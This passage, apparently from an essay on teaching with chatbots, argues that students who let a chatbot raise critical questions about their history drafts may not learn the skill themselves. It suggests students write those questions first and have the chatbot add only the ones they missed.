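Even so, the second student has not done all the thinking, because the chatbot found the fourteen-year gap, and that was the step most like a historian's work. A student who always gets such questions from a chatbot might end up like the Turkish students with the tutoring version, who did very well in practice but no better than anyone else in the exam. After a few essays, the teacher should ask students to write the awkward questions about their drafts themselves, and have the chatbot add only the ones they missed.
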